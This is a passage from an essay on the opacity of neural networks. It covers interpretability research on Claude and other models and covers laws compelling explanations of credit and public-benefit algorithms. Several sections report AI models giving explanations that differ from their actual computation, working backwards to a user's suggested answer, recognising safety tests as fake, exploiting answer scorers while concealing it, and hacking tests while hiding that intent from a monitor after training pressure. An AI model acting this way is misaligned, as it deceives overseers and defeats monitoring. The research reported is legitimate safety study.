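A list of concepts doesn't explain how the model uses them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method for connecting features into an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from one particular input to one particular output. It works roughly like this:

1. Train a set of features that can stand in for the units in each layer of the model. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they predict what the layer passes on.
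2. Run the original model on the input and record which features are active. Add a correction wherever the features predict the layer's output wrongly.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection between them.
4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and group features with similar meanings.
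5. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The method treats two parts of the model as fixed for the chosen input, so researchers can add up the features' contributions. If a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1.2. If a "capital" feature contributes another 0.5, the "Austin" feature receives 1.7.

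One of the fixed parts is *attention*, which moves information from one word to another, so the diagram shows which information the model moved but not why. The corrections in step 2 have no interpretation, and they can be large. Without them, the best set of features for a small test model matched the original model's next token only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. Step 4 typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections may remain.

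*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The researchers asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for the two-step route than a plausible story, because changing the intermediate step produced the answer that the diagram implied. But the diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

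### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful test because most readers know how it works and can check the answer. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had calculated the sum using two paths in parallel.

One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handled only the last digits. A feature that works like an entry in an addition table responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

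When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do arithmetic through whatever weights gave correct answers. If a bank asked such a model why it had marked down an applicant, the bank might likewise get a textbook account of sound lending unrelated to the model's calculation.

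The 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts that contained no sums, such as a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the feature helped the model predict that date. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An auditor with black-box access would have seen only correct dates and sums, and the model's own description of its method would have misled her.

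### A quarter of the prompts

These examples are some of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their most consistent finding, they say, was the enormous complexity behind simple answers. A complete diagram would be too large for a person to take in.

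Two medical examples show how uneven the results are. The first produced an explanation that a doctor could use. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, and asked the model what other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision because it had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fitted the other candidate diagnosis.

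The other patient was a breathless man with swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a blocked heart artery contributed to this sensible suggestion, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the question. The researchers could see that the model had represented the diagnosis, but it was much less clear why.

They also warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and a search that never raises false alarms finds such faults one time in four. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault is still

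(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16 per cent

so she has learned very little.

The work partly supports Kroll, because careful experiments produced knowledge about a model that many people would have called a black box. But his claim that power produces all inscrutability is hard to reconcile with the other three quarters of the prompts, where the methods failed. Anthropic owned the model, wanted the answer and could run any experiment it liked. Nobody at the company had chosen to keep these computations opaque, though better methods may eventually explain them.

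### Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders

In the same month as Anthropic's results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on the practical task of recognising harmful requests, including disguised ones. They reasoned that if features captured a model's concepts, people should be able to use them to do something that simpler methods couldn't.

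The simpler method was a *linear probe*. A researcher labels requests as harmful or harmless, records the model's internal activity for each, and fits a weighted sum of the unit values that separates the two groups. This does not require finding features. The team fitted its detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on about 3,850 from other sources, some of them disguised in new ways.

The probes were almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector based on the best single feature couldn't separate the requests it had been fitted to. A detector based on about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on requests in the new disguises. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A probe given the autoencoder's description of the activity instead of the activity itself also did worse, which suggests that the description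 leaves out something important.

The features did help the team notice a flaw in its own data. Harmful and harmless requests differed in trivial formatting details, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a detector could use those details to tell them apart. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could find such flaws about as well.

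Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field, and made research on them a lower priority. They also doubted whether models contain a set of "true concepts" for researchers to discover. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work on problems where it could measure progress.

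The probe's success shows that a company can supervise a model cheaply without understanding it, but probes are less useful for making the model less opaque. Somebody has to decide to look for harmful intent and label thousands of examples before a probe can find it, so a probe would not have alerted anyone to the asthma problem in the pneumonia study. The probe also shows only that the model's activity contains information about harm, not how the model uses it.

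### Reading the words a model might say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published Anthropic's next major method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method looks only for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, rather than cataloguing every feature.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and each layer updates the list. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns the list into a score for every token that could come next. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the list at a middle layer would affect these scores, immediately and later in the text. The effect depends on the text, so they averaged it over a thousand texts. Suppose raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the score of the word "fraud" by 0.6 in a text about insurance, by 0.2 in a police report and by 0.1 in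 a recipe. The average is 0.3. If that number is high while the model reads a loan applicant's letter, it counts towards "fraud" in this measure, even if the model never writes the word.

Apart from a step that rescales the numbers, the calculation is

scores = W × J × h

where h is the list at the middle layer, J is a table of average effects on the final list, and W is the model's own table for turning that list into scores. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. For each layer it produces a ranking of words, and a person reads the top few.

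On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens picked up a fault in code the model was reading, and showed that the model had recognised some search results as an attempt to trick it. In some safety tests the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had identified the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those concepts, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it hadn't before. An auditor who read only the model's answers could have concluded that it was safer than it was.

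The researchers also call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. When they suppressed the concepts it detects, the model could still write fluently and draw simple inferences, though it struggled with harder reasoning. This suggests that much of the model's processing happens outside what the lens can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the way people can describe a plan for a shopping trip but not how their brains adjust their posture.

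The words also need interpretation. If "fraud" ranked high for an applicant's letter, a loan officer would know that the letter had made the concept of fraud prominent in the model, but not whether the model represented the applicant as a possible fraudster or as a victim. She could remove the concept and see whether the assessment changed. She would then know more than she could have learned from the old loan network, but still not which sentence in the letter had been decisive, or why.

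### Size, and the order of training

These results don't settle whether the remaining opacity is permanent. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) tried to identify which property of networks causes opacity. He counts only the opacity that remains when an expert can inspect the network, so his argument doesn't address secrecy.

He calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, an input leads to an output, and *training-opaque* if they can't say how the training data led to the weights. He then considers five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity: networks are large, they use continuous quantities, they are nonlinear, their inner units have no assigned meaning, and they learn from small batches of data in some order. To test a property, he adds it to a simple model that everyone can understand and asks whether the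 model becomes opaque.

Only size makes a model inference-opaque on this test. People can follow a decision tree with three branches, even though it is nonlinear, but nobody can follow one with a million. Similarly, if a formula adds up evidence word by word, a person can grasp that eight positive words in a film review outweigh four negative ones, but not a balance among thousands. Søgaard also argues that units with no assigned meaning don't make a model opaque, since people have no trouble when physicists multiply volume by density and call the result mass.

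This last point is less convincing. Mass is useful because it appears in many other explanations, whereas the scattered grey areas that activate a unit in Burrell's digit network appear in none. Her spam filter might weigh as many words as that unit weighs pixels, yet only the filter has parts a person can name. Søgaard can reply that a unit connected to three pixels would be easy to describe, so size is still the cause. He admits he has no proof that size is the only cause, and he hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

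If he is right, a summary of a large network has to sacrifice either brevity or accuracy. He describes the task as finding a smaller model that minimises

(disagreement with the original) + λ × (size of the smaller model)

With a low λ, the explanation is accurate but too long to read, and raising λ shortens it but often makes it wrong. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights without much loss, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

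Training-opacity comes from the order of the data. Take a model with one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each outcome in the training data. If the outcomes are 1 and then 0, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If they are 0 and then 1, the weight ends at 0.5. Nobody can explain why the same data produced different models without knowing the order.

The controller has a choice here, because a developer can record the order and replay the training. Søgaard accepts that the history is inaccessible only if nobody kept it. But he estimates that a full account must summarise at least m × n² interactions for n weights and m batches of data. For the bank's 1,101 weights and a thousand batches, that is about 1.2 billion interactions. Keeping the record therefore removes secrecy and carelessness as obstacles, but the record is still difficult to read.

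### How hard it is to find a circuit

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the limit using computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), they examined the search for circuits, parts of a network that can produce its answer without the rest.

The loan network has 50 units, so it has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible subsets. If a computer tested a million subsets a second, finding the smallest one that still gave a particular applicant's answer could take more than 35 years. With 300 units, there would be more subsets than atoms in the observable universe.

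A cleverer method might avoid testing them all, as CORELS did with lists of rules. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search are *NP-hard*, which means they are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. If a widely believed mathematical conjecture is true, no method can solve these versions quickly on every network. Many stay hard even when the researcher limits features of the network or the circuit, or accepts an approximate answer.

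Unlike Rice's theorem, these results apply to the loan network, because they concern how long a search takes, not whether it can ever end. They also don't depend on secrecy. For both reasons, they are the best mathematical support for the claim that inscrutability can be a necessary feature of complex software, but they leave many questions open.

Hardness in this sense means that every fast method fails on some networks, but these worst cases may be strange networks that training never produces. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet companies plan routes every day because real maps are easier than the worst ones and a nearly shortest route is good enough. Nobody has shown whether the trained networks people use are among the easy cases.

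People may also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues identified some less demanding searches that are fast. One finds a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one unit it can't do without. A researcher can switch off the loan network's units one after another until the answer changes, then restore the last one. This takes at most fifty steps. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary units, but the restored unit matters, and she can examine it.

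Finally, a developer can choose networks that are easier to search, such as OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. So under the theorems, a controller can avoid some of the hardness by design, but the resulting model isn't guaranteed to be good enough for the task.

### Whether explanations can keep up

Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations may never catch up with the growth of models. People can absorb only so much, and too much detail makes an explanation worse, so explanations stay about the same length while models grow. An explanation that mentions a hundred quantities compresses the loan network by a factor of about 11, and GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, by a factor of 1.75 billion. Sarkar concludes that an explanation must lose more information as the model gets larger, unless it lists everything.

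Training data have the same problem. He calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

The number of weights may be the wrong thing to count, though. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet an engineer can often predict its behaviour from its temperature and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Sarkar himself uses the flow of fluids to show that the lowest level of detail may be the wrong one. If large models have a level of description as useful as temperature, an explanation could be short without losing what matters. The Texas and California features suggest that such levels exist for some answers. DeepMind's results and the failure of Anthropic's method on three quarters of prompts are reasons to doubt that one exists for everything a model does.

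Sarkar thinks losing the race matters less than it seems. People use plenty of tools they can't explain, astronomers predicted the planets' movements for centuries with a theory that put the earth at the centre, and most uses of AI have low stakes. This argument is reasonable for a program that completes search queries, but it doesn't help someone who has been refused a loan, and Sarkar agrees that explanations are important where mistakes do serious harm. He adds that the same large model may serve both kinds of use, and that customers tend to prefer a cheaper or better-performing model to one they can understand. If he is right about customers, their choices will widen the gap even where researchers could have narrowed it.

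### Who gets to look inside

All of these methods require access to a model's internal activity, and most require changing it. Outsiders can do this with open models, but not with Claude or OpenAI's leading models, because the companies don't release the weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model, and the lens's developers have published results for several others online. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but not Anthropic's findings about its own models.

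An experiment by Anthropic shows how much such access can help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score a model's answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, and one failure is weak evidence. But the result fits Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In this case, a company's decision about access determined whether competent people understood the model.

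Controllers also affect how much anyone can learn from a model's written reasoning, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on heavily. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be more informative than Claude's account of its addition, because the earlier words become part of the model's input and can influence the answer. But the reasoning doesn't always show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues caught Claude working backwards from an answer that a user had suggested for a hard calculation, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to that number.

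Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that was being trained to write programs. It sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote plainly that it was going to do so. A second model could read this and flag the cheating. The researchers then penalised the first model for writing down such intentions. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning them but kept cheating, and the second model no longer detected it.

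In that experiment, the developer's training turned reasoning that people could read into reasoning that misled them, without making the model more complex. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to apply strong training pressure directly to written reasoning, even though this means tolerating some unpleasant text. If a developer ignores this advice, the model's reasoning looks cleaner to customers and regulators, who can't tell from the text alone that training has changed what the model writes down.

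## 2018 to 2026: laws that compel disclosure

A legislature can take the decision about access away from the controller. If the power claim is right, a legal duty to explain should lead controllers to give explanations they could have given all along. If complexity is the obstacle, the duty should lead to vague answers, breaches of the law, or lenders giving up complex models.

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit or worsen a customer's terms to give the customer specific written reasons, or explain how to get them. The detailed rules, known as Regulation B, require the lender to name the main factors its system actually scored. The lender may not just say that the customer fell short of the required score, or tick the closest reason on a standard form.

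But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Under the official commentary, for example, a lender must name "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. A lender could score applicants on an arbitrary trait, such as the colour of their socks, and comply by naming it. Selbst and Barocas conclude that credit law deals almost entirely with inscrutability, so a lender can satisfy it without showing that its grounds for refusal are defensible.

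### Whether complexity is an excuse

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that supervises consumer lending. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the law doesn't allow lenders to use models so complex that they can't identify why they refused somebody, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The bureau added in a footnote that lenders who explain a complex model with a simpler approximation, the practice Rudin criticises, must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible.

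The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the bureau's reasons were that guidance going beyond the statute is unlawful, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if it reduces the burden on companies. These general reasons don't include a finding that complexity excuses lenders from giving specific reasons for their decisions. The act and Regulation B still require those reasons, and the passages the bureau relied on make no exception for complicated software. A court could therefore reach the same conclusion without the circular, though lenders have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it.

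A bank using the loan network can meet part of this demand. One unit in the network calculates twice an applicant's debts minus his income, in thousands of dollars, so it passes on 10 for a man with debts of 15 and an income of 20. A typical borrower has debts of 10 and an income of 30. Replacing the man's debts with the typical figure lowers the unit's output to 0 (2 × 10 − 20), and so does replacing only his income (2 × 15 − 30). His higher debts and his lower income each account for the whole 10, and the bank can name both.

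With fifty units, the ranking of the twenty facts depends on which borrower the bank treats as typical and on whether it changes the facts one at a time or together. The official commentary accepts more than one method of comparison, so the bank can give true reasons even though there may be no single correct list of reasons.

### A score that nobody had to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Two women, identified in court papers as OQ and CK, found this information hard to obtain.

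A German lender refused OQ a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also pointed out that its customers, the lenders, made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to disclose more, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden.

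The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA had the information but said it made no decision, and the lender that decided didn't have the information, so neither would have owed OQ an explanation. The judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which closed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). In a passage quoted by the law firm Michalsons, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the court's first chance to interpret the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The case then returned to Wiesbaden, where the judges had to consider whether German law allowed such scoring.

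The gap came from a division of labour between two companies, not from difficult mathematics, and a ruling about who counts as the decider was enough to close it. SCHUFA had defended its weights as a secret for years, but it could evidently build a readable score when it wanted to. In 2025 it announced a new score that adds up points for twelve criteria, so that consumers can calculate it themselves.

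A lender can still avoid explaining a score, because the right to an explanation covers only decisions that a computer makes alone or nearly alone. If a loan officer gives real weight to other evidence, the applicant may lose that right, even if the score hurt her badly.

### Ten euros a month

CK's case was about what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as too weak. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency claimed a trade secret, went to court and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and the judges thought this didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score.

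The agency gave her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again. A Vienna court then asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. According to the facts in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert wanted CK to receive:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the formula behind the score;
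- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different facts earned the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. There was good reason to check it, because the information she had received implied that she was a very good credit risk, which was hard to reconcile with a refusal over 10 euros.

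The expert's list suggests that the system resembled the point scores Rudin recommends. If so, the agency could have told CK in a few sentences which facts had lowered her score the most, instead of answering "equal weighting".

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that a controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in the words of its press release. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF reads the judgment as creating a genuine right to an explanation, meant to let people challenge decisions. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't serve that purpose, because neither is concise or intelligible to the person who receives it, so the agency could not have complied by handing CK its algorithm.

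SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the court thought it could be appropriate to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is Felten's what-if question, which the bank can answer even for its network. But the bank chooses which changes to mention. If it uses twenty facts about an applicant, it can choose from 20 single facts and 190 pairs to vary. If it would rather not discuss her postcode, it can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have been enough.

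CK couldn't have learned much from the formula, but an expert acting for her could have used it to check whether the agency's plain-language account was true. A controller who supplies only the plain-language account is asking people to trust it. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind Kroll and his colleagues described could reduce the need for trust without exposing other customers' scores.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU rejected such a blanket rule. A controller that claims a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR's preamble had already stated that trade secrets shouldn't lead to a refusal of all information. The judges in *Loomis* let the company's claim of secrecy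 stand, whereas the European procedure requires an independent body to examine such claims.

### Spain's electricity discount

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code in 2018 after concluding from technical documents that the program was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount. The government refused, and two lower courts agreed with it, citing intellectual property and the danger that attackers would find weaknesses in a program connected to sensitive personal records.

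In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to give it access. The judges accepted that both interests can limit access to public information, but didn't think either justified complete secrecy here. They treated openness about such programs as part of citizens' ability to check how the state applies the law, and thought outside scrutiny could also help make code more secure.

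This court ordered the release of code, while the court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* called an algorithm an inadequate explanation. The rulings differ mostly because of who was asking. CK was a customer who wanted to know why she couldn't have a telephone contract, whereas Civio had people who could read a program. BOSCO also applies conditions set out in a published regulation, so anyone with the regulation and the code can look for the line where they differ, as with the bank's three written conditions. Publishing the loan network's 1,101 weights would give Civio much less to work with, because no regulation states what the scores should be.

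### Developers of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to do much of what Kroll wanted. Since August 2025 they have had to document a model's structure, what training optimised, where the data came from, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. They must also publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, request access to source code, order developers to correct faults, and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

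The Commission's first requests for information can obtain only what a developer knows or has on file. That includes information companies have deliberately left out of their system cards, such as details of the training data, but not why a model behaves as it does, unless somebody has found out. The power to test a model is more promising for explaining its behavior, since testing can produce knowledge the developer never had.

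The EU has postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess people for credit or jobs. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that develops a language model must already account for it to the Commission, but until December 2027 the Act's high-risk rules on testing and record-keeping won't bind a bank that uses the model to judge applicants' letters.

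Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of leading developers. How much the audits reveal will depend on the kind of access auditors get.

Two companies have promised closer supervision without a law requiring it. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. If an evaluator had been working at OpenAI that spring, they might have asked about the improvised message board in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators arrived after the attack was over. But a company can withdraw its pledge, and unless a law sets the terms, the company also decides what evaluators may see and publish.

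The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, gives some idea of what companies disclose when little compels them to. It scores developers out of 100 on whether they publish details such as their data sources, computing power and test results.

| Edition | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | about 40 |

The researchers changed both the companies and the questions between editions, so the fall in scores after 2024 partly reflects a harder test. Comparing companies within one edition gives better evidence. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. All three train large neural networks that nobody can fully read, so complexity can't explain the 81-point gap in what they publish.

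### A test for when to force disclosure

The courts in these cases had to judge each claim of secrecy separately, with little guidance on which claims to suspect. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a general test. They borrow the idea of an *agent* from economics: someone who acts on another's behalf, often with interests of their own and knowledge the other lacks. A public office that awards benefits is plainly an agent of the public. They argue that banks and employers are also agents of the public for some purposes, because the law forbids them to discriminate and outsiders can't see how hard they try to comply.

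This is a stretch for a private bank, whose managers would say they act for its shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that people disagree about how far such public duties extend. But their test doesn't depend much on the label, because it requires only that the controller doesn't suffer all the harm its mistakes cause and knows more about them than anyone else does.

Agents of this kind may put too little effort into a system, or put it into avoiding mistakes that would embarrass them. Software moves this freedom to the people who design or buy the system. Amazon, for example, built a program to screen job applications and trained it on its own past hiring, which had favoured men. That one decision about data brought the bias of many separate hiring decisions into the program.

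Cofone and Strandburg therefore want controllers to publish an *error profile*, which shows how often the system makes each kind of mistake about each group. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person and false if it is wrong from society's point of view. For a bank, refusing a good borrower is a false negative, and accepting a bad one is a false positive. Publishing the profile reveals nothing useful to cheats or competitors, and certain patterns in it would oblige the controller to justify itself.

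Suppose the bank's network assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two districts:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Would repay, but refused (false negatives) | 70 | 140 |
| Would not repay | 300 | 300 |
| Would not repay, but accepted (false positives) | 90 | 20 |
| All errors | 160 | 160 |
| All loans granted | 720 | 580 |

The bank can truthfully advertise that its network is right about 84 per cent of applicants in both districts. But it refuses one in five good borrowers in district B and only one in ten in district A, while most of its bad loans go to people in A. Seventy per cent of applicants would repay in both districts, so Chouldechova's result about different base rates doesn't explain the gap. Requiring a higher score from people in B would produce this pattern.

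Cofone and Strandburg's test would now require the bank to explain itself. It might show that a default in B costs it more, or that it has less data about people there. If the explanation isn't convincing, a regulator could require details of the training data, the goal of the training and the cut-off, and ask for more sensitive material only if those details raised further doubts. Some imbalances are easy to justify. Wrongly refusing food aid to a hungry family is worse than granting it to a family that doesn't need it, so a good system would make more false positives than false negatives.

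The test will often raise suspicion when groups do have different base rates, because a system can then hardly avoid having different error rates for each group. The controller may rebut the suspicion by citing those base rates, but would at least have to defend the records they come from.

The errors are harder to count than they look in the table, because the bank never learns that 140 of the people it refused in district B would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a controller can estimate such figures, for example by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. The bank could also lend to a random tenth of the people it would normally refuse. It would then make 28 of these loans in A, of which about 7 would be repaid, and 42 in B, of which about 14 would be repaid. This would suggest that refused applicants in B are better risks, but the samples are so small that the bank would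 have to repeat the exercise to be sure.

Cofone and Strandburg count it against a controller if it has no error figures, and suggest that regulators might forbid the system. In the meantime, regulators can compare outcomes. Anyone with the bank's records can see that it lends to 72 per cent of applicants in A and 58 per cent in B, and such a marked difference would be enough to justify demanding an explanation.

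### Gaming, innovation and security

Controllers defend secrecy mainly by arguing that people would otherwise cheat. Cofone and Strandburg think this is true only if four conditions hold. The system must rely on a rough stand-in for what it is meant to measure. The applicant must be able to change the relevant fact, the change must be worth her while, and it must not make her more suitable.

Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it accepts ten hours of volunteering as proof, anyone can qualify in a weekend or two. Hardly anyone will fake ten hours a week over five years, about 2,600 hours, so the charity can publish that rule. Cofone and Strandburg think rules that are both accurate and easy to cheat are rare, and they want the controller to prove that it has one. An example is police identifying gang members by watching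 a secret hideout, since they would lose their evidence as soon as the gang found out and moved.

The bank accepts many bad borrowers from district A, so it can't be very worried about undeserved loans there. In district B it refuses many good borrowers, so an applicant who learned the rule and adapted to it would quite likely be correcting the bank's mistake.

They add that when a system combines many variables, applicants usually can't tell which changes would help them. That is true of people working by hand, but anyone who has a network's weights can calculate how each fact affects the score, just as an auditor can, and use a computer to search for the changes that take the least effort. Even an unreadable network can therefore be easy to cheat once its weights are public, which is a good reason to give them to an inspector and not to everybody.

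The innovation argument for secrecy is that nobody will pay to develop a system if competitors can copy it. The law normally limits trade secrets by letting competitors take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. Neither is realistic for a credit score, because competitors see only scattered decisions and the company may hold the only data needed to build it. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the company needs to recover its costs. Secrecy has hardly any justification if a public office wrote the program or paid for it, as with BOSCO. It also makes no sense for a system that performs badly, since society gains nothing by rewarding its inventor.

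Cofone and Strandburg discuss terrorists and tax cheats under gaming, rather than treating security as a separate defence of secrecy. They also mention that judges already examine national security material in private. The security risk is greater with general-purpose models, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

Their answer to all three worries is to disclose different things to different audiences:

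- Everyone would see error profiles, the distribution of decisions, the system's purpose and general facts about its training data.
- An applicant would learn what she needs to correct a mistake or improve her chances.
- Auditors, expert agencies or a court would examine code and weights under a duty of confidentiality.

They admit that these intermediaries are also agents with their own interests. An auditor who depends on the company for his next contract may not examine it thoroughly.

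### Where the controller has nothing to disclose

Cofone and Strandburg's article is mainly about deliberate secrecy, but it also discusses what they call technical opacity. They argue that the controller determines how opaque a model is by choosing which kind to use, and that opaque and explainable models often differ little in performance. Even a controller that can't explain its model, they add, can disclose information that helps to hold it accountable, such as its data, aims and errors. They conclude that people shouldn't take claims about technical opacity at face value.

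The first two points are well founded for credit and criminal risk scores, where Rudin and the Duke team found readable models that did about as well as opaque ones. They are much weaker for pictures and language, where no readable model comes close. The third point holds for every system in this history, from Horizon to OpenAI's agents. It was possible to disclose Horizon's error log in 1999 and the alerts that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026.

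But developers can't always disclose what people want to know. The Commission couldn't make OpenAI explain why training produced agents that looked for one another, because the company has only a hypothesis. If a law demanded explanations that even a developer's own researchers can't find, the developer would either give none or offer a plausible story, like Claude's account of how it does addition.

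Legislators can still require controllers to look for an answer. They could make a developer retrain a comparable model without the suspected cause, or pay outsiders to do so, and some answers would turn out to be unknown only because nobody had looked for them. If the search fails, legislators are left with the rule the CFPB drew from credit law in 2022, that a lender may not use a model if it can't give the reasons for the model's decisions. The rule probably costs a bank little if it has twenty facts about each applicant, since a readable model is likely to predict almost as well. But a bank that wants a language model to judge applicants' letters would have to pay people to read them instead.
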